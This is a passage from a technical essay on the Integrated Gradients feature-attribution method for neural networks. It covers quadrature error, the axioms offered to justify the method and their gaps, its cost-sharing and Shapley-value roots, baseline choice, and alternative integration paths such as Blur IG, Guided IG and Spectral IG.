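Captum and Alibi use *Gauss–Legendre quadrature* by default, which uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights. With $m$ points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property in networks for graph data, such as molecules, built entirely from polynomial operations. A network with four of the paper's nonlinear blocks needs only eight points for an exact result, apart from rounding. Ordinary ReLU networks have no such guarantee.

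Fifty steps are often too few. In Swain and Singhi's test on about 40,000 photographs, the average relative error with evenly spaced points was 0.374 at 32 steps, 0.166 at 64 and 0.066 at 128, which is still above the 5% target. Language models can need even more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. Results for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models stabilized at around 500 steps, while those for a Qwen model varied more, and the experiments used 1,000 for it. A default of 50 is reasonable for a first look, but users should turn on the check.

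A relative error can also mislead when $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ are nearly equal, because dividing by their small difference makes even a tiny gap look large. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the absolute gap for each example as well as a relative one.

### Errors that cancel in the sum

A small gap in the sum does not guarantee that the individual attributions are accurate, because errors in different features can cancel. Take the score

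$$F(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1),$$

where $f$ is the saturation function, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(2, 2)$. The first feature raises the score by 1 in the first half of the line, and the second raises it by 1 in the second half. Five right endpoints give them 0.8 and 1.2. Both attributions are wrong by 20%, but they add up to exactly 2, the true difference.

As Swain and Singhi point out, the gap in the sum is only a lower bound on the total error. If $e_i$ is the error in feature $i$, then

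$$\Big| \sum_i e_i \Big| \le \sum_i |e_i|,$$

and an image has more than 100,000 features whose errors can offset each other. A large gap therefore proves that the attributions are inaccurate, whereas a small one proves little.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the hidden approximation error directly. A ReLU network has a constant gradient within each of its linear regions. To get exact attributions, they computed where the line from baseline to input crosses between regions, took one gradient per region and weighted it by the length of the line inside that region. They compared these with the usual approximate attributions for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, choosing the number of steps by the completeness check from the 2017 paper. They also counted how many steps each approximation needed to come within 5% of the exact attributions.

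| Network | Average error after the completeness check | Steps for 5%, left endpoints | Steps for 5%, trapezoidal rule | Gradients for the exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 137 | 92 | 2,583 |
| Medium | 24% | 150 | 92 | 3,579 |
| Large | 45% | 269 | 223 | 14,065 |

The average step counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000 steps, so they are somewhat too low. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found lucky cases in which, for example, 5 steps gave an accurate result but 4 or 6 gave a very poor one. A user who adds steps only until the sum matches may stop at such a lucky case. The trapezoidal rule was better on average, though not for every image. According to *SyReNN* (2021), the official implementation of Integrated Gradients adopted the rule because of these results.

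The exact method works only for networks made of piecewise-linear parts, which excludes transformers. A simpler check that works for any network is to double the number of steps and compare the two lists of attributions feature by feature. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for models of the Earth system, reporting the correlation between attributions at $m$ and $2m$ steps alongside the gap in the sum. The attributions changed little after 4 steps, far fewer than the image and language networks needed. Correlation can miss errors in a few features or in the overall scale, so it makes sense to look at the largest individual changes too.

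Even when computed exactly, attributions can hide effects that cancel inside the network. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the Integrated Gradients integral among all the routes from input to output. Adding up the routes that start at a pixel gives that pixel's attribution. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they examined a hidden unit that was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. Its outgoing routes had strong positive and negative effects that nearly cancelled. An attribution near zero can therefore mean that a feature had no effect or that its effects cancelled.

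### The 2017 images and molecules

Sundararajan and colleagues first applied the method to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using a black baseline and the score of the top class. They compared the heatmaps with those from gradient × input and judged that Integrated Gradients better reflected the distinctive features of each image. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the method also highlighted a leaf. They argued that such context may contribute to a prediction, so a good attribution can extend beyond the object. But the heatmap alone does not show whether the network used the leaf or the method highlighted it by mistake.

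The retinal photograph example has a similar weakness. The attributions were concentrated on a few spots that matched visible lesions, so it is plausible that the network uses the lesions. But the conclusion that it focuses on their edges is based on the signs of the attributions in a single published photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues did not report altering the edges to see whether the grade changed. They suggest that such heatmaps could help specialists trust the network and decide borderline cases, but they did not test this with doctors.

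The chemistry examples make more use of the attribution values. The networks predict whether a molecule will be active against a biological target, such as a protein. Their inputs describe each atom by its type, and each pair of atoms by the bond between them or their distance in the molecule. In the baseline, all of these features are zero. For one molecule, pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. If the baseline's score is near zero, completeness implies that the atoms themselves contributed the remaining 57% or so.

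In another of these networks, W1N2, several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. A chemist would expect an atom's surroundings to matter. Sundararajan and colleagues inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond affected the prediction identically.

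This is the strongest of the examples because the network's design confirmed what the attributions had suggested. However, it isn't evidence that Integrated Gradients is better than simpler methods. Two atoms with identical effects and identical features also have equal plain gradients, so gradient × input would have exposed the same fault. The example also doesn't show that unequal attributions have the right sizes.

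Testing the sizes requires networks whose correct attributions are known. *WOMBAT* (2026) provides such a benchmark for molecules, and Integrated Gradients fails on some of its patterns. The paper traces these failures to the intermediate inputs, in which every atom is only partly present. Small shifts in activation spread from atom to atom and change the output, producing a spike in the gradient. One of the analysed inputs, at $\alpha = 0.98$, is almost identical to the real molecule. Using more steps would not remove this error, because the spike is part of the exact integral.

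## Why this formula rather than another?

Many formulas satisfy completeness, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions and not how to divide that sum among the features. The case for Integrated Gradients therefore needs further arguments. Sundararajan and colleagues based theirs on *axioms*, properties they thought every attribution method should have, because they did not trust experiments to distinguish errors in the method from errors in the model.

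### Same total, different shares

A *path method* replaces the straight line of Integrated Gradients with any path $\gamma(t)$ that runs from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$. Feature $i$ receives

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt,$$

where $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the speed at which feature $i$ is changing. On the straight line this speed is always $x_i - x'_i$, which gives the formula for Integrated Gradients.

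Take the score $x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The score rises from 0 to 1, and its derivatives are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$. On the straight line both features equal $t$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2t^2\, dt = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If $x_1$ changes first, the score doesn't move while $x_1$ rises, because $x_2$ is still 0, so $x_1$ receives 0. Then $x_2$ rises and receives the full 1. In the opposite order, $x_1$ receives 1 and $x_2$ receives 0. The *Shapley value* averages each feature's credit over all possible orders, so here it gives each feature $1/2$.

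Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise of 1 to it. Raising either feature alone leaves the score at 0, so the Shapley value credits whichever is raised second, which again averages to $1/2$ each over the two orders. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. I think it depends on the question being asked, since removing either feature would bring the score to 0, but only $x_1$ limits the score at this input.

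The same function shows that Integrated Gradients can be unstable. At the input $(1,\ 1.01)$ the method attributes everything to $x_1$, and at $(1,\ 0.99)$ it attributes everything to $x_2$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that networks with ReLU or max functions can produce such jumps, and that limiting how fast the gradient changes rules them out.

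### The axioms

Write $A_i(F)$ for the attribution of feature $i$ when the score is $F$. Besides completeness, the 2017 argument uses five axioms.

| Axiom | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and $F(x) \neq F(x')$ | $A_i(F) \neq 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | $F(z) = G(z)$ for every input $z$ | $A_i(F) = A_i(G)$ for every $i$ |
| Dummy | $F$ does not depend on $x_i$ at any input | $A_i(F) = 0$ |
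| Linearity | $H = \alpha F + \beta G$ | $A_i(H) = \alpha A_i(F) + \beta A_i(G)$ |
| Symmetry | swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$, and $x_i = x_j$, $x'_i = x'_j$ | $A_i(F) = A_j(F)$ |

Gradient × input violates sensitivity when the score saturates, but it satisfies the other four axioms. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should not depend on which of these weights the network has. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which replace the gradient with their own backward rules, violate this axiom.

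The dummy axiom requires that a feature with no effect on the network's output get zero attribution. Linearity means attributions combine the same way scores do, so the attribution for the cat logit minus the dog logit is the cat attribution minus the dog attribution. Symmetry gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1 in $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, they must receive the same attribution.

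The dummy and linearity axioms together explain why derivatives matter so much. Suppose two differentiable scores $F$ and $G$ have the same derivative with respect to $x_i$ everywhere. Then $F - G$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, so the dummy axiom gives feature $i$ an attribution of 0 for the difference, and linearity makes its attributions for $F$ and $G$ equal. Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that a feature's attribution can depend only on the input, the baseline and the score's derivative with respect to that feature. This holds for the Shapley value too, although people usually compute it without gradients.

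### The origin in cost sharing

The formula is older than deep learning. Economists studied how to divide the cost of a shared service among its users. In their problem, $x_i$ is the demand of user $i$ and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all demands. The users correspond to features, their shares of the cost to attributions, and zero demand to the baseline.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the underlying theory in a 1974 book on games with very many tiny players. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) credits Billera, Heath and Raanan with turning it into a pricing rule, and cites their 1978 paper on internal telephone billing. Aumann–Shapley pricing charges for each unit of a good its average marginal cost as demand for all goods grows proportionally from zero to the actual amounts. Multiplying each good's price by its demand gives Integrated Gradients with a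 zero baseline.

The *Shapley–Shubik* method treats each user as either present or absent. Let $v(S)$ be the score when the features in the set $S$ have their input values and all others have their baseline values. With $n$ features, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where the sum runs over all sets without $i$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

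This method also has a uniqueness theorem. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies dummy, linearity, efficiency (another name for completeness) and anonymity, which means that relabelling the players only relabels their shares. The theorem doesn't conflict with Integrated Gradients, because it concerns functions of sets. For both $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2^2$ in the example above, $v$ is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. A rule that uses only $v$ therefore gives both scores the same attributions, whereas Integrated Gradients also uses the scores at intermediate feature values.

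Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add that the theorem doesn't determine $v$. One can define $v$ by inserting baseline values for the unknown features, or by averaging the score over all training examples that share the known feature values. Suppose the model computes $y^2$ and ignores a second feature $x$. The input has $x = y = 5$, a combination that is very rare in the data, while all other examples have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2 equally often. The average score is about 2.5, and the score at the input is 25. Because $x = 5$ occurs only together with $y = 5$, knowing either value raises the average from 2.5 to 25, so each feature receives half of the increase, or 11.25. These attributions satisfy the Shapley axioms for this $v$, even though the model never uses $x$. Averaging also credited unused features in a linear model of diabetes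 progression that ignored seven of its ten features, whereas inserting baseline values gave all seven an attribution of zero.

### The 2017 claims and their gaps

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their formula in two steps. They first concluded that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They based this on *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, in which Friedman (2004) proved that cost-sharing rules of a certain kind are sums of path methods. They then offered a proof that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

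"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy all these axioms. It objects that the Shapley value takes too much computation and evaluates mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data. These objections are practical, so the axioms alone did not single out Integrated Gradients, even in the original argument.

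Lundstrom and colleagues found that the step from cost sharing to networks fails. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's share is negative, but a network's score can fall as a feature increases. Their counterexample uses the score $x_1 x_2$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 0)$, with a path that makes a detour:

$$(0,0) \to (0,1) \to (1,1) \to (1,0).$$

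The score stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second as $x_1$ changes, and falls back to 0 on the third as $x_2$ changes. The attributions are therefore $(1, -1)$, although the score and $x_2$ each have the same value at both ends of the path. This method satisfies all four axioms in the claim. It is still a path method, but Friedman's theorem covers only *monotone* paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether a method that is not based on paths could satisfy the four axioms.

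Their repair adds an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. For scores with continuous derivatives, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the score non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions. The result extends to most ReLU networks, with a condition on how the paths meet the points where the network isn't differentiable. It doesn't single out the straight-line path that Integrated Gradients uses, since the Shapley value is also an average of monotone path methods.

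The symmetry claim has a different gap, because the axiom applies only to features with the same baseline value and the same input value. The 2017 proof considers a path on which $x_i$ is ahead of $x_j$ for a stretch, and constructs a symmetric score that changes only during that stretch. The two features then get unequal attributions, which violates the axiom, so they must move together. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out that if either value differs between the features, nothing forces the path to be straight.

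Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a compact example for two features between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

On this path, features that cover the same distance move together, so the method preserves symmetry. But for the score $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1/2)$, it gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 each.

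Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and would not abandon the straight-line path without justification. However, *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes one practical alternative, which adapts its path to reduce noise, and includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas also correct the conditions for completeness. The 2017 paper requires the score to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere in the input space, but the gradient must exist almost everywhere on the path. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the two features are equal all along the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so the derivatives exist nowhere on it and Integrated Gradients is undefined. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for scores of limited steepness, provided that the gradient exists almost everywhere on the path.

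### Four sets of assumptions that lead to the straight line

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four corrected uniqueness results. Each shows that Integrated Gradients, wherever its integral exists, is the only method in a given set of candidates that satisfies a given list of assumptions.

| Candidates | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
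| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods, for analytic scores only | Division of products by exponent, continuity under Taylor approximation |

*Affine scale invariance* means that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions if the model is adjusted to match. This property extends the symmetry argument to features that start or end at different values. If we rescale every feature that differs from its baseline to run from 0 to 1, these features all have the same endpoints, so symmetry requires them to move together. Undoing the rescaling turns their path into the straight line from baseline to input.

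The axiom doesn't cover nonlinear changes of scale. If a model received $u = x_2^2$ instead of $x_2$, as when an area replaces a length, the score $x_1 x_2^2$ would become $x_1 u$. Integrated Gradients would then give $1/2$ to each input, instead of $1/3$ to $x_1$ and $2/3$ to $x_2$, although the model's predictions would be the same. The Shapley values would not change.

*Proportionality* requires that when the baseline is zero and the score depends only on the sum of the features, each feature receives credit in proportion to its value. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(1, 2)$, the score is 1 and the required attributions are $1/3$ and $2/3$. The Shapley value gives $1/2$ each, because neither feature alone raises the score above zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for features of a model.

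*Symmetric monotonicity* compares attributions per unit of change. If $F$ never responds more strongly to $x_i$ than $G$ does to $x_j$, anywhere in the box between baseline and input, then

$$\frac{A_i(F)}{x_i - x'_i} \le \frac{A_j(G)}{x_j - x'_j}.$$

A feature that equals its baseline value must also receive 0. This is enough to derive the $1/3$ in the first example. The derivative of $x_1 x_2^2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which is also the derivative of $G = x_2^3/3$ with respect to $x_2$. Both features change by 1, so applying the inequality in both directions makes their attributions equal. $G$ depends only on $x_2$, so dummy and completeness assign $x_2$ the whole rise of $1/3$, and $x_1$ must therefore receive $1/3$ in the original score. For ReLU networks, the theorem also needs non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that works without derivatives.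 Comparing derivatives across features makes good sense for pixels, which share a scale, but less for a model that combines age with blood pressure.

The last result assumes that each feature's share of a product of powers is proportional to its exponent. It also assumes that attributions for a score's Taylor approximations, which are sums of such products, approach the attribution for the score itself. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with baseline zero, $x_1$ then gets $100/101$ of the total. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this equitable and the Shapley value's equal split naive. But an equal split is reasonable for someone asking what happens when a feature is absent, because setting either feature to zero makes the whole score zero. The theorem covers only *analytic* scores, those that equal their Taylor series near every point, which excludes ReLU networks. However, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that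 attributions for smoothed versions of a ReLU network approach those for the network itself if the straight line from baseline to input avoids the network's bends almost everywhere.

In every row, one assumption is the main reason the Shapley value is excluded: the restriction to a single path, proportionality, symmetric monotonicity, or division by exponent. Few people would require any of these of an attribution method before knowing which formula the requirement leads to. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat them as signs of the contexts in which Integrated Gradients is preferable, and think a single best method is unlikely to exist. In cost sharing, no rule can have every desirable property.

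### How much the axioms decide

The axioms are rules for dividing credit among the input features. They require that attributions sum to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, that features the network doesn't use get zero attribution, and that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. These advantages are good reasons to reject some simpler methods.

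The axioms have less direct effect on a large image network than the theorems might suggest. The dummy axiom applies only to pixels that the network ignores on every possible image, and the symmetry axiom only to pixels that can be swapped on any image without changing the output. Few pixels of a trained network are likely to meet either condition. The axioms restrict the choice of method mainly by ruling out methods that violate them on simple artificial functions, such as those used in the proofs.

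They also take the baseline as given. Integrated Gradients satisfies them with any baseline, even though different baselines can give different attributions.

On the WOMBAT benchmark, attributions affected by gradient spikes satisfied completeness and the other axioms, because the spikes are part of the exact integral, but the attributions were still wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues' conclusion that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method is therefore too strong. Whether the scores suit a user's purpose is an empirical question, and the answer depends primarily on the baseline and the inputs along the path.

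## How do the baseline and the path change the result?

Integrated Gradients multiplies each average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

In the simplest example, the input is a single pixel $x$, running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the score $f(x) = 1 - x$ measures darkness. A black pixel scores 1, and the gradient is −1 everywhere. Integrated Gradients gives this pixel an attribution of $(0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0$ with a black baseline and $(0 - 1) \times (-1) = 1$ with a white one. Both satisfy completeness because each attribution equals the pixel's score minus the baseline's score, which is 1 for black and 0 for white. But the zero attribution doesn't explain why the network found the picture dark. In a photograph, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline likewise leaves the black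 ball blank, as gradient × input does.

### Which pixels each baseline hides

A different baseline moves this blind spot to other pixels, and it also changes the images along the path.

| Baseline | Pixels that score zero | Other consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black ones | The network sees darkened copies of the photograph |
| White | White ones | The network sees washed-out copies |
| Average colour of the training images | Those of that colour | The copies lose contrast and fade into a flat tone |
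| Blurred copy of the photograph | Those in evenly coloured areas | The baseline may still contain evidence for the class |
| Random noise | Hardly any | The noise shows up in the heatmap |
| Another photograph | Those that happen to match | The other photograph's content affects the heatmap |

The blurred baseline reduces the total that the method divides among the pixels. If a network gives a sharp photograph of a dog a score of 0.9 and the blurred copy 0.6, the attributions add up to only 0.3, which is the amount the fine detail added to the score.

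Using noise as the baseline can make the heatmap noisy. If the score is the sum of all the pixels, for example, each pixel's attribution is $x_i - x'_i$, so the heatmap is the photograph minus the noise.

Programs often subtract the average colour of the training images from a photograph before the network sees it. A baseline of zeros entered after that step represents the average colour instead of black, so Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour.

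Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, training samples and blurred images among the common baselines, and argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) calls dependence on the baseline the most notable practical limitation of Integrated Gradients. It cites a 2020 article on this dependence by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in the online journal Distill.

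### Averaging over training images

If no single baseline is right, one response is to average over many. *Expected Gradients*, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, takes its baselines at random from the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is one sample of the Integrated Gradients integral, taken at a random position $\alpha$ on the line from a random baseline to the input $x$. The attributions sum to $F(x)$ minus the average score of the training images.

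Computing a full integral for each of 100 baselines, with 50 steps per integral, takes 5,000 forward and backward passes. A program can instead choose a new baseline and a new $\alpha$ for every pass, so that 200 passes cover 200 baselines. The estimate is then random, and its error shrinks only slowly with more passes, as with SmoothGrad.

In the one-pixel example, each baseline gives the black pixel an attribution equal to the baseline's brightness. Expected Gradients therefore gives it the average brightness of that pixel in the training images, perhaps 0.45. This is better than zero, but part of the blind spot remains. For any linear score, averaging over baselines gives the same result as using the average training image as the only baseline, so pixels of average colour still get zero attribution. The two methods can differ when the score is nonlinear.

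*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) includes Expected Gradients and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline in a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Pixels were ranked by positive attribution, and each method's score was its insertion test result minus its deletion test result, so higher is better. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Expected Gradients scored 0.086 and Integrated Gradients 0.076. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Expected Gradients scored 0.198 and Integrated Gradients 0.209. In both networks, Expected Gradients placed slightly less of its positive attribution on the labelled object than Integrated Gradients did. Averaging over training images may still be a fairer comparison in principle, but these results are no reason to expect better heatmaps from it.

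### What the straight line passes through

The baseline also determines which images lie between it and the photograph, and the network's gradients at all these images count equally.

Integrating gradients along a path can add noise even where the score isn't changing. In one short step along the path, pixel $i$ receives $g_i\, \Delta x_i$, where $g_i$ is its gradient and $\Delta x_i$ is the change in its value. These amounts add up to the change in the score during the step. If the score is flat, their sum is near zero, but the individual amounts need not be. Suppose two pixels each brighten by 0.1 while their gradients are 5 and −5. The score doesn't change, but the first pixel's attribution rises by 0.5 and the second's falls by 0.5. Both amounts remain in the final heatmap, and dividing the path into smaller steps doesn't remove them, because they are part of the exact integral.

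Myana and colleagues followed the output along the path for 100 ImageNet photographs over 200 steps and found that it was flat at first, changed rapidly and then levelled off. Murphy and Shrestha, also using 100 photographs, found that most of the absolute attribution from Integrated Gradients built up early, while the images were still close to the baseline. This does not prove that the early attribution is noise, because the score may also be rising there, as it did in the darker half of the fireboat example.

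Murphy and Shrestha isolate the problem better in a two-dimensional experiment. They added a small bump to a simple function, moved it around a circle centred on the baseline, and recorded the attributions at the point $(1, 1)$. Although the bump never came near that point, the attributions changed substantially whenever it crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point.

This happens because the gradient near a bump points towards its top. If the top lies slightly to one side of the line, say towards larger $x_1$ and smaller $x_2$, the gradient has a sideways component in that direction all the way past the bump. As a result, $x_1$ gains credit and $x_2$ loses the same amount, even though the final score is the same as it would be without the bump. Murphy and Shrestha call these effects *shadows*. In an image network, a feature of the function that only matters for very dark pictures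 could similarly affect the heatmap of a bright one.

### Taking another route

*Blur IG*, introduced by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan in 2020, replaces dimming with blurring.

1. Blur the photograph until hardly any structure remains, and use the result as the baseline.
2. Reduce the blur in small steps until the photograph is sharp.
3. At each step, multiply every pixel's gradient by the change in its value, and add up the products.

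Pixels at an edge change a lot as the picture sharpens, while pixels inside an even surface hardly change, so outlines tend to receive more attribution. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, with attributions concentrated along the object's silhouette. It is hard to tell from such a heatmap whether the network relies on the outline or the outline stands out only because of the path.

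*Guided IG* lets the network's gradients choose the route. It starts from a black image and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and find the pixels where it is smallest in absolute value.
2. Move those pixels towards their values in the photograph and leave the others where they are.
3. Multiply each moved pixel's gradient by the distance it moved, and add the product to its attribution.

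The route thus postpones moving the pixels with large gradients, in the hope that their gradients will be smaller by the time they move. This also changes how much credit each feature gets. Take the score $x_1 + x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$. At the baseline the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so Guided IG in its simplest form moves $x_2$ first, which doesn't change the score. It then moves $x_1$ with a gradient of 2. As a result, $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 0, although changing $x_2$ at the input would alter the score. Myana and colleagues object more generally that avoiding large gradients discards informative signal along with the noise.

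Guided IG is also slow, because each image on the path depends on the gradient at the previous one, so a program can't process the images in batches. On ResNet101, Myana and colleagues measured 31.7 milliseconds per step, compared with 9.4 for Blur IG and 1.6 for Integrated Gradients.

*Spectral IG*, the proposal by Kim and colleagues, goes from coarse structure to fine detail without blurring. It treats the difference between photograph and baseline as a matrix, one for each colour channel. *Singular value decomposition* writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

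$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each pattern is the product of one column and one row, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. Large patterns usually hold the broad layout of the picture, small ones its texture and noise. The path switches on the large patterns first. Pattern $i$ starts to appear at position $(1 - \omega)(1 - \sigma_i/\sigma_1)$ and takes a further $\omega$ of the path to reach full strength. Kim and colleagues use $\omega = 0.4$. The largest pattern then appears between 0 and 0.4, one half its size between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. Setting $\omega = 1$ restores the straight line.

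With the network ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs, Spectral IG scored 0.342 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.312 for Blur IG, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.159 for Integrated Gradients. Spectral IG also led on the two other networks, and it took only about 16% longer than Integrated Gradients. It didn't score highest in every test, though. For example, Blur IG did slightly better with ResNet18 on photographs of flowers.

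Kim and colleagues show that the first $k$ patterns together give the best rank-$k$ approximation of the difference. They add that this result justifies the order of the patterns but is not evidence about faithfulness. In a pilot study on text, where large patterns have no such visual meaning, Spectral IG came close to Integrated Gradients only for large values of $\omega$.

There is a further cost that a tiny image reveals. Let the photograph have three white pixels and one black one, at the bottom right, on a black baseline:

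$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.17 & 0.72 \\ 0.72 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.17 & 0.28 \\ 0.28 & -0.45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the two patterns appear one after the other, the black pixel first rises to 0.45 and then returns to 0, while the top-left pixel becomes brighter than white. Suppose the score is the black pixel times the pixel above it. The score is 0 at both ends of the path, but the black pixel receives about −0.22 and its neighbour 0.22. Raising either pixel never lowers this score, so a negative attribution makes little sense. Lundstrom and colleagues' non-decreasing positivity rules out such attributions, and the straight line avoids them because no pixel reverses direction. Spectral IG keeps completeness but does not guarantee non-decreasing positivity.

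### Giving later images more weight

*Path-Sampled IG* keeps the straight line and varies the starting point. Kamalov and colleagues choose a random point on the line, use it as the baseline, and average the attributions over all such points. They prove that no sampling is necessary. A gradient at position $\alpha$ counts only for the baselines that lie before it, and with uniform sampling a fraction $\alpha$ of them do, so

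$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \alpha\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The attributions now add up to the score at the input minus the average score along the line, which is no longer ordinary completeness.

The method's main claimed advantage is stability. If the gradient consists of a signal plus independent noise at every point, the weight $\alpha$ reduces the variance of the attribution to one third. Simulations with three small functions and artificial noise confirmed this. But the weight also shrinks the signal. For a linear score, it halves the attribution but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of its original value, so the signal-to-noise ratio gets worse. The ratio would improve only if most of the signal lay near the photograph.

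In image networks the score often rises early and then levels off. The saturation function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but Path-Sampled IG attributes only 0.25 to $x$, which caused the whole rise. The method brings back part of the problem that Integrated Gradients was meant to solve. Kamalov and colleagues did not test it on a trained network.

Murphy and Shrestha's own method, *Reveal-IG*, shifts the emphasis to later images differently. It replaces each image on the path with a cloud of noisy images and attributes changes in the network's average score over the cloud. Every colour value $z_i$ in the cloud follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. At the start the mean is the average colour and the standard deviation is 1, in units of the normal variation between photographs. At the end the mean is the photograph's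 own value and the standard deviation is 0.25. With $G$ for the average score, each colour value receives

$$a_i = \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\, d\mu_i + \int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i}\, d\sigma_i,$$

where both integrals follow the path from the first cloud to the last. The first term credits the move towards the photograph's value and the second the growing certainty about it. A pixel of average colour, which never moves, can therefore still receive credit through the second term if the score isn't linear.

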